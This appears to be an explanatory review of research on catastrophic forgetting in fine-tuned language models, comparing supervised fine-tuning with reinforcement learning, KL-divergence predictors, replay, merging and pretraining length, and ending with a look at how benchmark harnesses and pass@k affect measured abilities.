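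With code pretraining, the share of their starting knowledge that models lost fell slightly as they grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Forgetting rose from 6.8% to 8.0% of all questions, but starting knowledge grew faster. Someone who tested only the three sizes in this range could conclude from the rise that larger models forget more.

Harmon and colleagues write in one passage that larger size increases backward transfer from instruction tuning, and shortly afterwards that larger size tends to reduce it. The table also shows that the answer depends on how backward transfer is measured. It was lower in the two largest models than in the two smallest as a share of all questions, but it rose with each increase in model size as a share of the questions the model couldn't yet answer. Larger models gained fewer correct answers because they already knew more of them before tuning.

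Guessing may exaggerate how much less the larger models forget. Smaller models guess more often, so more false forgetting remains in their results after the correction for luck. If the models guessed at random among four options, this remaining error could account for about half of the fall from 17% to 9% in the instruction-tuning results. Forgetting in these Qwen models is still more likely to decrease with size than to increase.

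None of this shows that Luo's result was wrong. Harmon and colleagues point out that studies of continual learning usually report much more forgetting than they found in widely used models. Academic experiments often train a model on a series of narrow tasks, as in the two-weight example, where nothing in task B preserved task A. Companies mix their data and presumably check general benchmarks before releasing a model, so they would rarely release one that had forgotten too much. Fine-tuning probably does more damage when nobody checks for it than released models suggest.

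Size doesn't prevent forgetting either. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that a 67-billion-parameter model had become worse at completing sentences after instruction tuning.

### Losses beyond factual knowledge

Most studies of forgetting measure knowledge, but people also notice when a model stops following instructions or loses track of a conversation. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measures such changes with tests drawn from 28 existing benchmarks. It divides the results into what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions about format, tools and earlier turns of a conversation.

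The researchers did the further training themselves, which gave them more control than comparing released models would. They trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general data. They used supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), or one followed by the other. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

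One of their results shows how standard tests can miss a loss. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 Next scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% higher on a test of instruction-following, but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages. These changes are relative to the model's original score, so a 16.4% fall from a score of 60 would be about 10 points.

Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage, and the effects differed a great deal between model families. These are some of the larger changes after training on legal data:

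| Measure | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting tasks with incomplete instructions | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Length and detail of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Keeping track of a conversation | −16.6% | −10.2% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% |

The Llama models also lost 29.4% on the multilingual tests, while Gemma was largely unaffected. The Qwen models were generally steadier, though they also did worse on the multilingual tests.

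Thede and colleagues count any systematic change that makes a model less useful as forgetting, not only a drop in task performance. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers, though, and they don't show that a model has lost the ability to write long ones. Declining an incomplete request may also be sensible if the alternative is guessing what the user meant. The researchers acknowledge that some of these changes are trade-offs. The multilingual results are better evidence of a lost ability, because those tests have right answers.

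DPO caused much less change. Under matched training conditions, the average fall was 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning reversed some of the damage, reducing the Llama models' loss in instruction-following from 13.5% to 1.7%. Supervised fine-tuning may not have erased this ability, since further training removed most of the loss so easily.

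CapTrack found no consistent effect of model size on forgetting. Some losses, including those in mathematics and in citing sources, were worse in the small and medium models, but others showed no trend. These results fit poorly with any general rule that larger models forget either more or less than smaller ones.

The researchers also tested whether broader training data would help by replacing the legal mixture with an equal amount of general instruction data, keeping the models and settings the same. Some abilities declined less and others declined more, with no overall advantage. This experiment is better evidence than Harmon and colleagues' grouping of released models, but the legal mixture was already half general data, so the contrast was smaller than one between code alone and a broad mixture.

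CapTrack has the weakness that Harmon and colleagues identified in older studies, because it compares average scores. A model could lose some correct answers and gain as many others without changing its average. Language models also judged 14 of CapTrack's 52 measures. The measured changes varied by only 1.1 percentage points on average across ten different judges, which is small next to the largest losses.

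### Mixing the old weights back in

If training has damaged a model, one cheap remedy is to average its new weights with its old ones, known as model merging. In the simplest form, each merged weight is

w = α · w_old + (1 − α) · w_new

where α is between 0 and 1. Harmon and colleagues tried this and a related method on three models, and it didn't reliably help. Mixing even a little of the starting model into Qwen2.5-Coder or OpenThinker3 made the result worse. The merged OpenThinker3 often repeated words or numbers without ever reaching an answer. OpenThinker, an earlier model in the same series, improved slightly.

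The researchers suspect that merging fails when training has moved the weights too far. Averaging two distant sets of weights may not produce a working model. To measure the distance, the researchers treated each model's weights as a single vector and compared the length of the change with the length of the original vector. The change was 1.8% for OpenThinker, just over 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

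However, the distance doesn't predict how much a model forgets. OpenThinker's weights moved the least of the three, but it lost 12.6% of the questions, compared with 8.4% for OpenThinker3 and 7.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder. This can happen because which weights move, and in which direction, can matter more than how far they move. In the two-weight example, task A's second input is zero, so changing w2 by any amount has no effect on the task, while even a small change to w1 affects it.

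Thede and colleagues had more success with merging. The more of the original model they mixed in, the less the merged model forgot, but the less it improved at legal tasks. They found the same trade-off with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Neither method fully protected the model's earlier skills while keeping the new one.

### Compression

Developers also change a finished model's weights to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits, but at 4 bits the software has to round each weight to one of the 16 values available in its block. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, usually those that seem to matter least.

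Both methods can damage one ability and spare another, even though, unlike fine-tuning, they don't require a new task. In the two-weight example, the weights (1, −1) solve both tasks. Rounding them to the nearest multiple of 0.3 gives (0.9, −0.9). The output on task B is still 0 because the two errors cancel, but the output on task A falls from 1 to 0.9. Pruning the second weight instead gives (1, 0), which still solves task A but outputs 1 on task B, where the target is 0.

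A small error in the trained weights matters more when the loss rises steeply around them. Near a minimum, moving one weight by δ raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. An error of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss if the curvature is 1, and 0.5 if it is 100. Weights in a flat region can therefore be rounded more coarsely for the same increase in loss.

*Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning* applies this reasoning to both quantisation and fine-tuning, since both change the pretrained weights. It proposes moving a model's weights to a flatter region of the loss landscape without changing the function the model computes.

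A tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another shows why this is possible. The weights 10 and 0.1 give the same output as 1 and 1. But with an input of 1, an error of 0.05 in the weight of 0.1 changes the output by 0.5, while the same error in either weight of 1 changes it by only 0.05.

The problem with averages applies to compressed models too. Rounding slightly changes the probability of every answer, so the model is most likely to change its answer on questions where its top two options were nearly tied. Some answers should change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the average score could stay almost the same. Thede and colleagues note that CapTrack would work on compressed models as well as retrained ones.

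Average loss is an even less sensitive check. Answers to arithmetic problems make up so little of ordinary text that compression could ruin a model's arithmetic while barely raising the loss.

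## Controlled experiments on forgetting

Because comparisons of released models can't isolate the causes of forgetting, researchers also train models themselves and change one thing at a time.

### One set of sums after another

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the classic experiment in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network the addition facts involving a 1, such as 4 + 1 = 5, and then trained it only on the facts involving a 2. The network learned the second set but forgot the first. As in the two-weight example, nothing in the second stage of training preserved the old answers.

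Researchers still use this design, with bigger models and more tasks. In *Sculpting Subspaces*, Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, one of them Meta's LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, on sequences of 5 and 15 tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic and judging reviews. They measured average accuracy on all the tasks after the last one. This score doesn't separate forgetting from poor learning. A model that averages 60% may have reached 80% on each task and then got worse, or it may never have got above 60%.

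Nayak and colleagues try to prevent forgetting by limiting how the weights can change. A weight matrix amplifies its input much more in some directions than in others, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition ranks these directions by strength. Before each new task, the researchers find the strongest directions and block changes to them, assuming that they hold most of what the model has learned. In support of this, they report that removing many of the weakest directions from pretrained models hardly affected performance. Their method's average accuracy was up to 7% higher than that of O-LoRA, a version of LoRA that keeps the weights added for different tasks from interfering with each other.

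*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports less favourable results for protecting the strongest directions. This method caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, but when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medicine and pathology, their own way of restricting the updates preserved substantially more of the model's earlier skills. They ran the rival method with the settings recommended in its paper, which may not suit a different model and task.

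### Two ways to learn from the same questions

Researchers can also change the answers a model learns from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same questions. The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. In mathematics and chemistry, the supervised copies learned from correct solutions by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement-learning copies wrote their own answers, and a program scored each one right or wrong. The researchers tested every copy on six benchmarks unrelated to its training task, covering skills such as general knowledge, instruction-following and programming.

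More forceful training usually produces both more learning and more forgetting, so a difference between single runs of each method might only reflect the chosen settings. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs, meaning the models for which no other run of that method learned more of the new task without forgetting more of the old ones.

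Scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly level as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain in the new skill came with a large loss on the old benchmarks. The researchers also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can, and found that it forgot less about opening and closing drawers with reinforcement learning. When they repeated the supervised chemistry training on larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the trade-off was much the same.

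*Retaining by Doing* gives exact figures for a similar comparison. Its supervised models learned from correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on each new task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
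|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Both models improved more at following instructions with supervised training than with reinforcement learning, so the two instruction-following rows don't compare forgetting at equal amounts of learning. In the other four rows, reinforcement learning taught the models about as much as supervised training or more, and caused almost no forgetting.

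After supervised training on number puzzles, the Llama model's score on a conversation test fell from 41.6% to zero. Its default behaviour may have changed, so that it began answering every request as if it were a puzzle. It seems unlikely that the model had lost everything it needed for conversation.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. Finding one took far more training runs than they could do with language models, so they designed a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit with the same parity (odd or even). For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different networks can score perfectly.

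The researchers first trained the network on 500 of these pictures and 500 pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Including checkpoints saved during training, they had about 500 results for each training method.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

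KL = sum over all answers of P · ln(P/Q)

P is the probability that the base model (the model before the new training) gives an answer, and Q is the probability that the trained model gives the same answer. The KL divergence is zero if training changed none of these probabilities. It gets large when the trained model almost never gives answers that the base model often gave.

Suppose the network sees a picture of a 4, and two different ways of training it further have these results:

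| | Before | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering 0 | 16% | 19.8% | 95% |
| Probability of each other even digit | 16% | 19.8% | 1% |
| Probability of each odd digit | 4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Total probability of a right answer | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| KL divergence from before | 0 | 0.43 | 2.09 |

Both networks are right 99% of the time. Network A has only stopped giving wrong answers, while B has also learned to output 0 for every even digit, which the task doesn't require. One supervised version of the experiment trained the network to do this by labeling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

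A curve fitted to the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). Results from reinforcement learning and supervised training lay along the same curve, and so did results from two supervised versions with different arbitrary labels. In the language models, the fit was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. If the relationship is reliable, developers could estimate forgetting by measuring the KL divergence on the new task alone. This would be very useful because nobody can list or test every old skill of a language model.

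The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer predictor of forgetting in the toy task, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on how the researchers measured it. This agrees with the results from released models. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested an earlier suggestion that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. In their runs, some weights stayed the same only because the 16-bit number format rounded away many small updates. When they repeated the training in 32 bits, performance was the same but no weights were left unchanged.

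A close correlation doesn't prove that a large KL divergence causes forgetting, since forceful training could increase both. The researchers therefore made "oracle" labels that were always right but stayed as close as possible to the network's existing answers. For each picture, they took the probabilities the network already gave to the right labels, scaled them up to total 100%, and drew a label at random using these scaled probabilities. In the example above, each even digit would have a 20% chance.

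Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. These two results are the study's best evidence because they show that supervised training needn't cause more forgetting. In this task, the difference in forgetting depended on which of the many right answers the network learned to give.

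### The model's own answers

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain its advantage. The model learns from its own current answers, which researchers call on-policy data, and training also makes its wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these with four training methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of the answers | Learns from right answers only | Learns from right and wrong answers |
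|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other models | Supervised fine-tuning: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

*Retaining by Doing* also concluded that the source of the answers explained the difference in forgetting, after simplifying its reinforcement learning one part at a time. Removing a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point had little effect, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm, which didn't compare each answer's score with those of other answers, learned less but still caused little forgetting.

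Training a model on its own answers can only reinforce what it already produces some of the time. If training keeps the right answers and discards the wrong ones, the relative probabilities of the right answers hardly change, much as with the oracle labels. A solution from another model may contain wording that the student would almost never produce, and imitating it changes many probabilities unrelated to whether the answer is right.

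Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores ends at the closest perfect solution. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet these conditions. The proof uses the KL divergence with P and Q swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the toy task (R² = 0.93).

*Retaining by Doing* reports a result that is puzzling given this reasoning. The researchers had each model answer every question five times before training, then fine-tuned it on its correct answers. These answers resemble the oracle labels, since they come from the model with the mistakes removed. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained to imitate a stronger model.

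Five answers are a tiny sample of what a model might say, and training on them twice may have taught the model those particular texts. Its KL divergence after training was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for reinforcement learning, so it had changed a lot even though the answers were close to what it would already have produced.

When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the questions, it forgot little or nothing and did as well on the new task as it did with ordinary supervised training. This method takes less computation than full reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step, but it requires a way to check answers and a model that is sometimes right.

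### Exceptions to the KL rule

*Retaining by Doing* found a much weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Over 18 combinations of model, task and method, the correlation was 0.52, which means that a straight line would account for only 27% of the variation. (The 0.71 in *RL's Razor* came from a curve, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

The rule held for reinforcement learning, which had the smallest KL divergence and forgot the least for both models and all three tasks. But it ranked the two supervised methods wrongly in four of the six cases, where the one with the larger KL divergence forgot less.

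KL values also don't seem comparable across tasks. After reinforcement learning on number puzzles, the small Llama model had a KL divergence of 70.6 but lost nothing on other tasks. A small Qwen model that learned MMLU from its own earlier answers had a KL divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14 points. Any safe limit would therefore have to be set separately for each task.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the rule on models learning new facts from documents. They didn't use reinforcement learning, because a plain document doesn't provide a score for right and wrong answers. For models trained on invented news stories, the correlations between KL divergence and forgetting ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. For models trained on biomedical texts, they ranged from −0.55 to 0.39, so in some cases models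 with higher KL divergence tended to forget less.

Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge that each of these correlations rests on six trained models. With six points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.55, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. These results are therefore weak evidence against the rule, and the 18 combinations in *Retaining by Doing* are stronger evidence against it. The rule seems better for distinguishing reinforcement learning from supervised training than for predicting how much a model will forget in a particular supervised run.

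Padmanabhan and colleagues had a clearer result about which skills suffer. These are scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before post-training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on the news stories:

| Test | Before post-training | After post-training | After fine-tuning on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Mathematics | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
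| Programming | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Mixed hard tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |

The skills that improved most in post-training later declined most. Across seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Part of this correlation arises because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the post-trained score, so a score that was high by chance would inflate both. Chance is unlikely to explain losses of 15 or 25 points, though. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had become worse at the mixed hard tasks in post-training, and fine-tuning on the news raised its score from 47.4 to 53.9, most of the way back to its original 56.5. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its state before post-training.

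One proposed method trains the model mainly to reduce the KL divergence. A frozen copy of the model is given the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model being trained has to match the copy's probabilities for that sentence without being given the beginning, so it has to store the missing information in its weights. With this method, the same Qwen model scored 44.2% on questions about the news, compared with 40.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and kept a score of 44.3% in mathematics.

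Much of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning came from its high learning rate. With a lower rate, the model still scored 45.2% in mathematics but answered only 36.3% of the news questions correctly.

### Why released models look different

Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and supervised training in released models. This doesn't contradict the controlled experiments, which compared models trained on the same questions. A company may use reinforcement learning for much longer than supervised training, or on tasks much further from what the model already does.

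*Retaining by Doing* uses a simple simulation to show how the distance to a training target affects forgetting. One bell curve represents a model's old knowledge and another represents its behaviour on a new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve to its target while leaving the first nearly intact. When the target was further away, reinforcement learning began to damage the old knowledge too.

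Reinforcement learning's advantage could also be hidden by precautions that developers take during supervised training, such as mixing data, checking models before release or using a low learning rate. Nobody can tell from the released models which of these precautions hid it.

### Replay

Replay, one of the oldest remedies for forgetting, mixes examples from earlier training into the new data. Those examples were missing when McCloskey and Cohen's network was trained on its second set of sums. But companies that publish a model's weights rarely publish the data they trained it on.

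Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use ordinary web text as a substitute. For every new example, they add ρ passages from a public collection, so training takes about 1 + ρ times as much computing. One passage for every two new examples would make it half as expensive again. They also add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

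total loss = loss on the new task + β · KL

A larger β protects old skills but makes the new one harder to learn. Replay and the penalty together reportedly preserved the general knowledge of Qwen models without hindering the new learning.

Riemer and colleagues trained the models with LoRA, which added less than 0.5% to the number of weights. They found that without replay or the penalty, this training could still cause severe forgetting, even with small datasets and few training steps. Many developers assume that training so few weights can't do much harm, but the added weights can change the effect of every original weight.

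The penalty was less reliable in Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the news stories, adding a penalty raised its mathematics score after training from 24.5% to only 27.6%. Riemer and colleagues also suggest that such penalties partly explain why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in *RL's Razor*, but Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one in those runs.

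Web text is also a limited substitute for the original data because it resembles only what a model saw in pretraining. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the skills from post-training were the most fragile, so replaying web text may do little to preserve instruction-following unless the developer also includes examples of instructions.

### Longer pretraining, more fragile models

How much a model forgets also depends on its earlier training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving as it saw more text. But after the researchers trained the checkpoints to follow instructions, the one from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one from 2.3 trillion,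 and about 2% worse on a school science test. Overall, the fine-tuned 3-trillion-token model was about as good as one pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

These checkpoints came from a single pretraining run that lowered its learning rate as it went, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text they had seen. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each model. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer.

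More pretraining therefore helps only if the benefit grows faster than the damage from fine-tuning. Suppose that doubling the pretraining data lowers the base model's loss by 0.05 but increases the damage from fine-tuning by 0.08. The fine-tuned model's loss will then be 0.03 higher. When fine-tuning makes noisier or larger changes to the model, extra pretraining starts to hurt earlier. Very gentle fine-tuning may avoid this but teach the model less.

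The researchers didn't see the reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That was only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model began to get worse at about 2,500. If the reversal depends on this ratio, which nobody has shown, the larger model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same point. This matters in practice because Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

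Some of what Springer and colleagues measured was poorer learning of a new task rather than forgetting, because longer-trained models followed instructions less well after the same fine-tuning. A lasting decline in a network's capacity to learn is called loss of plasticity. Researchers can test for it by training an old network and a fresh one on the same new task and comparing the results, whereas they test for forgetting by retesting a network on its old tasks.

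A network can forget old tasks without having trouble learning new ones, and the reverse can also happen. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot its first set of sums but learned the second without trouble. When Springer and colleagues taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about pictures, longer pretraining made it better at the new task, though it also forgot more of what it had known.

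## Whether the ability was new, hidden or erased

It is often unclear whether a higher score reflects a new ability or better access to an old one, and whether a lower score means an ability is gone or only hidden.

### Better scores from the same weights

Telling a new ability from a hidden one is easiest when the model's weights have not changed, because any gain must then come from better access to an ability the model already had. In 2022 researchers popularised prompts that tell a model to reason step by step. One such prompt roughly tripled GPT-4's score on the happy-number questions in March 2023.

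Current models usually reason before they answer without being prompted to, but their scores still depend on what happens to that reasoning afterwards. This is true of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on a flat grid. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

On the same day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task.

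The standard harness is the same for every developer's models. Between actions, it keeps the notes that the model selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
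| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores used different effort settings. At the "high" setting, which produced the 99.9%, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. With no effort, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the handling of long histories probably explains much of the difference.

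OpenAI had already described the problem in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output as before. OpenAI benefits from high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the explanation. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 also made a model forgetful by discarding its earlier reasoning.

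Software doesn't explain all of Astra's lead over Sol, though. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, a gap of about 55 points between the models themselves. TNW warns against comparing Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which didn't come from that harness. The standard score is fairer for comparing developers, but 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do.

### Many attempts at the same problem

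It is harder to tell whether training itself adds abilities. The main dispute is about reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, a method that has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming. Because this training can only reinforce answers that the model already sometimes produces, it may just make existing abilities more reliable.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving that problem within k attempts is

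1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 2% with one attempt, 28% with 16 and 99.4% with 256. A model can therefore fail a problem on nearly every test that allows one attempt and still be almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers collect n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as

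1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is right, the estimate for two attempts is 1 − 3/6, or 50%, because half of the possible pairs include the right answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually pulled ahead. On the Minerva problem set, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

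The next table tracks a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as it trains on olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. The test problems are others from Omni-MATH that the model didn't train on. MATH500 is a separate, easier set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
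| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Some of the early gain on one attempt probably comes from better presentation. The researchers gave the base model no worked examples, and its answers were often badly formatted or made no sense.

Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its score over 256 attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, and training raises that chance to 60% on one problem but lowers it to 0.01% on the other. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 2% to about 30%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from over 99% to about 51%.

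Yue and colleagues conclude that the training adds no new reasoning and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 within the allowed attempts. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

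The evidence that base models catch up with trained models is stronger than the evidence that they surpass them. In a comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 with 256 attempts, and three did on Omni-MATH. The clear losses in the table came later in training.

The researchers also found that training a model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions raised its pass@k well above the base model's at every number of attempts. This makes it less likely that the test simply favours base models.

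### Lucky answers and rare ones

Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts on each AIME problem, so a model could have reached the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model that guessed evenly among them would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts.

They therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model reached the right answer on 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was valid. On the AIME problems, after removing problems that looked easy to guess, they found valid solutions to five of six, with a seventh unclear. The trained model had valid solutions to a similar proportion of problems.

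The researchers may have marked these solutions generously. In one of the two that they print as correct, the model has to work out how many residents of a town own four items. It adds up the owners of each item and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. Its method was sound, but a strict marker wouldn't have accepted the working.

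The programming results followed the same pattern as the mathematics results. They are better evidence that the original models could do the work, because a program that passes a whole set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

A deeper problem is that pass@k sets no natural limit on the number of attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even generating tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. If training raised a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in two, most people would say it had gained an ability. But the base model already had about a 0.03% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. Whether the ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the researchers allow.

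### Longer training and the results of 2026

Another objection to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too soon. They leave open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base model. In their experiment, however, longer training lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts, even among the problems it was trained on.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports both gains and losses during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method under dispute. The model learned to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving others. As training continued, the losses increasingly offset the gains. The total number of solved problems can therefore fall even while the model solves new ones, and an average score can similarly hide forgetting.

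Some of this movement could be chance. A problem with a 0.3% chance of success on each attempt has a 54% chance of being solved within 256, so it may move in or out of the solved group even if the model hasn't changed. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers trained only on problems with no correct answers in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These are the problems where practice can affect pass@256, since a model that solves a problem one time in eight is already almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts.

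The starting model also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved the scores for both one attempt and 32 attempts. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint on worked solutions greatly improved the score for 32 attempts, and reinforcement learning afterwards slightly lowered it. Reinforcement learning may therefore appear to add nothing because an earlier stage has already provided the gain. This can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But a finished base model has seen more text than an early checkpoint, probably including many worked solutions.

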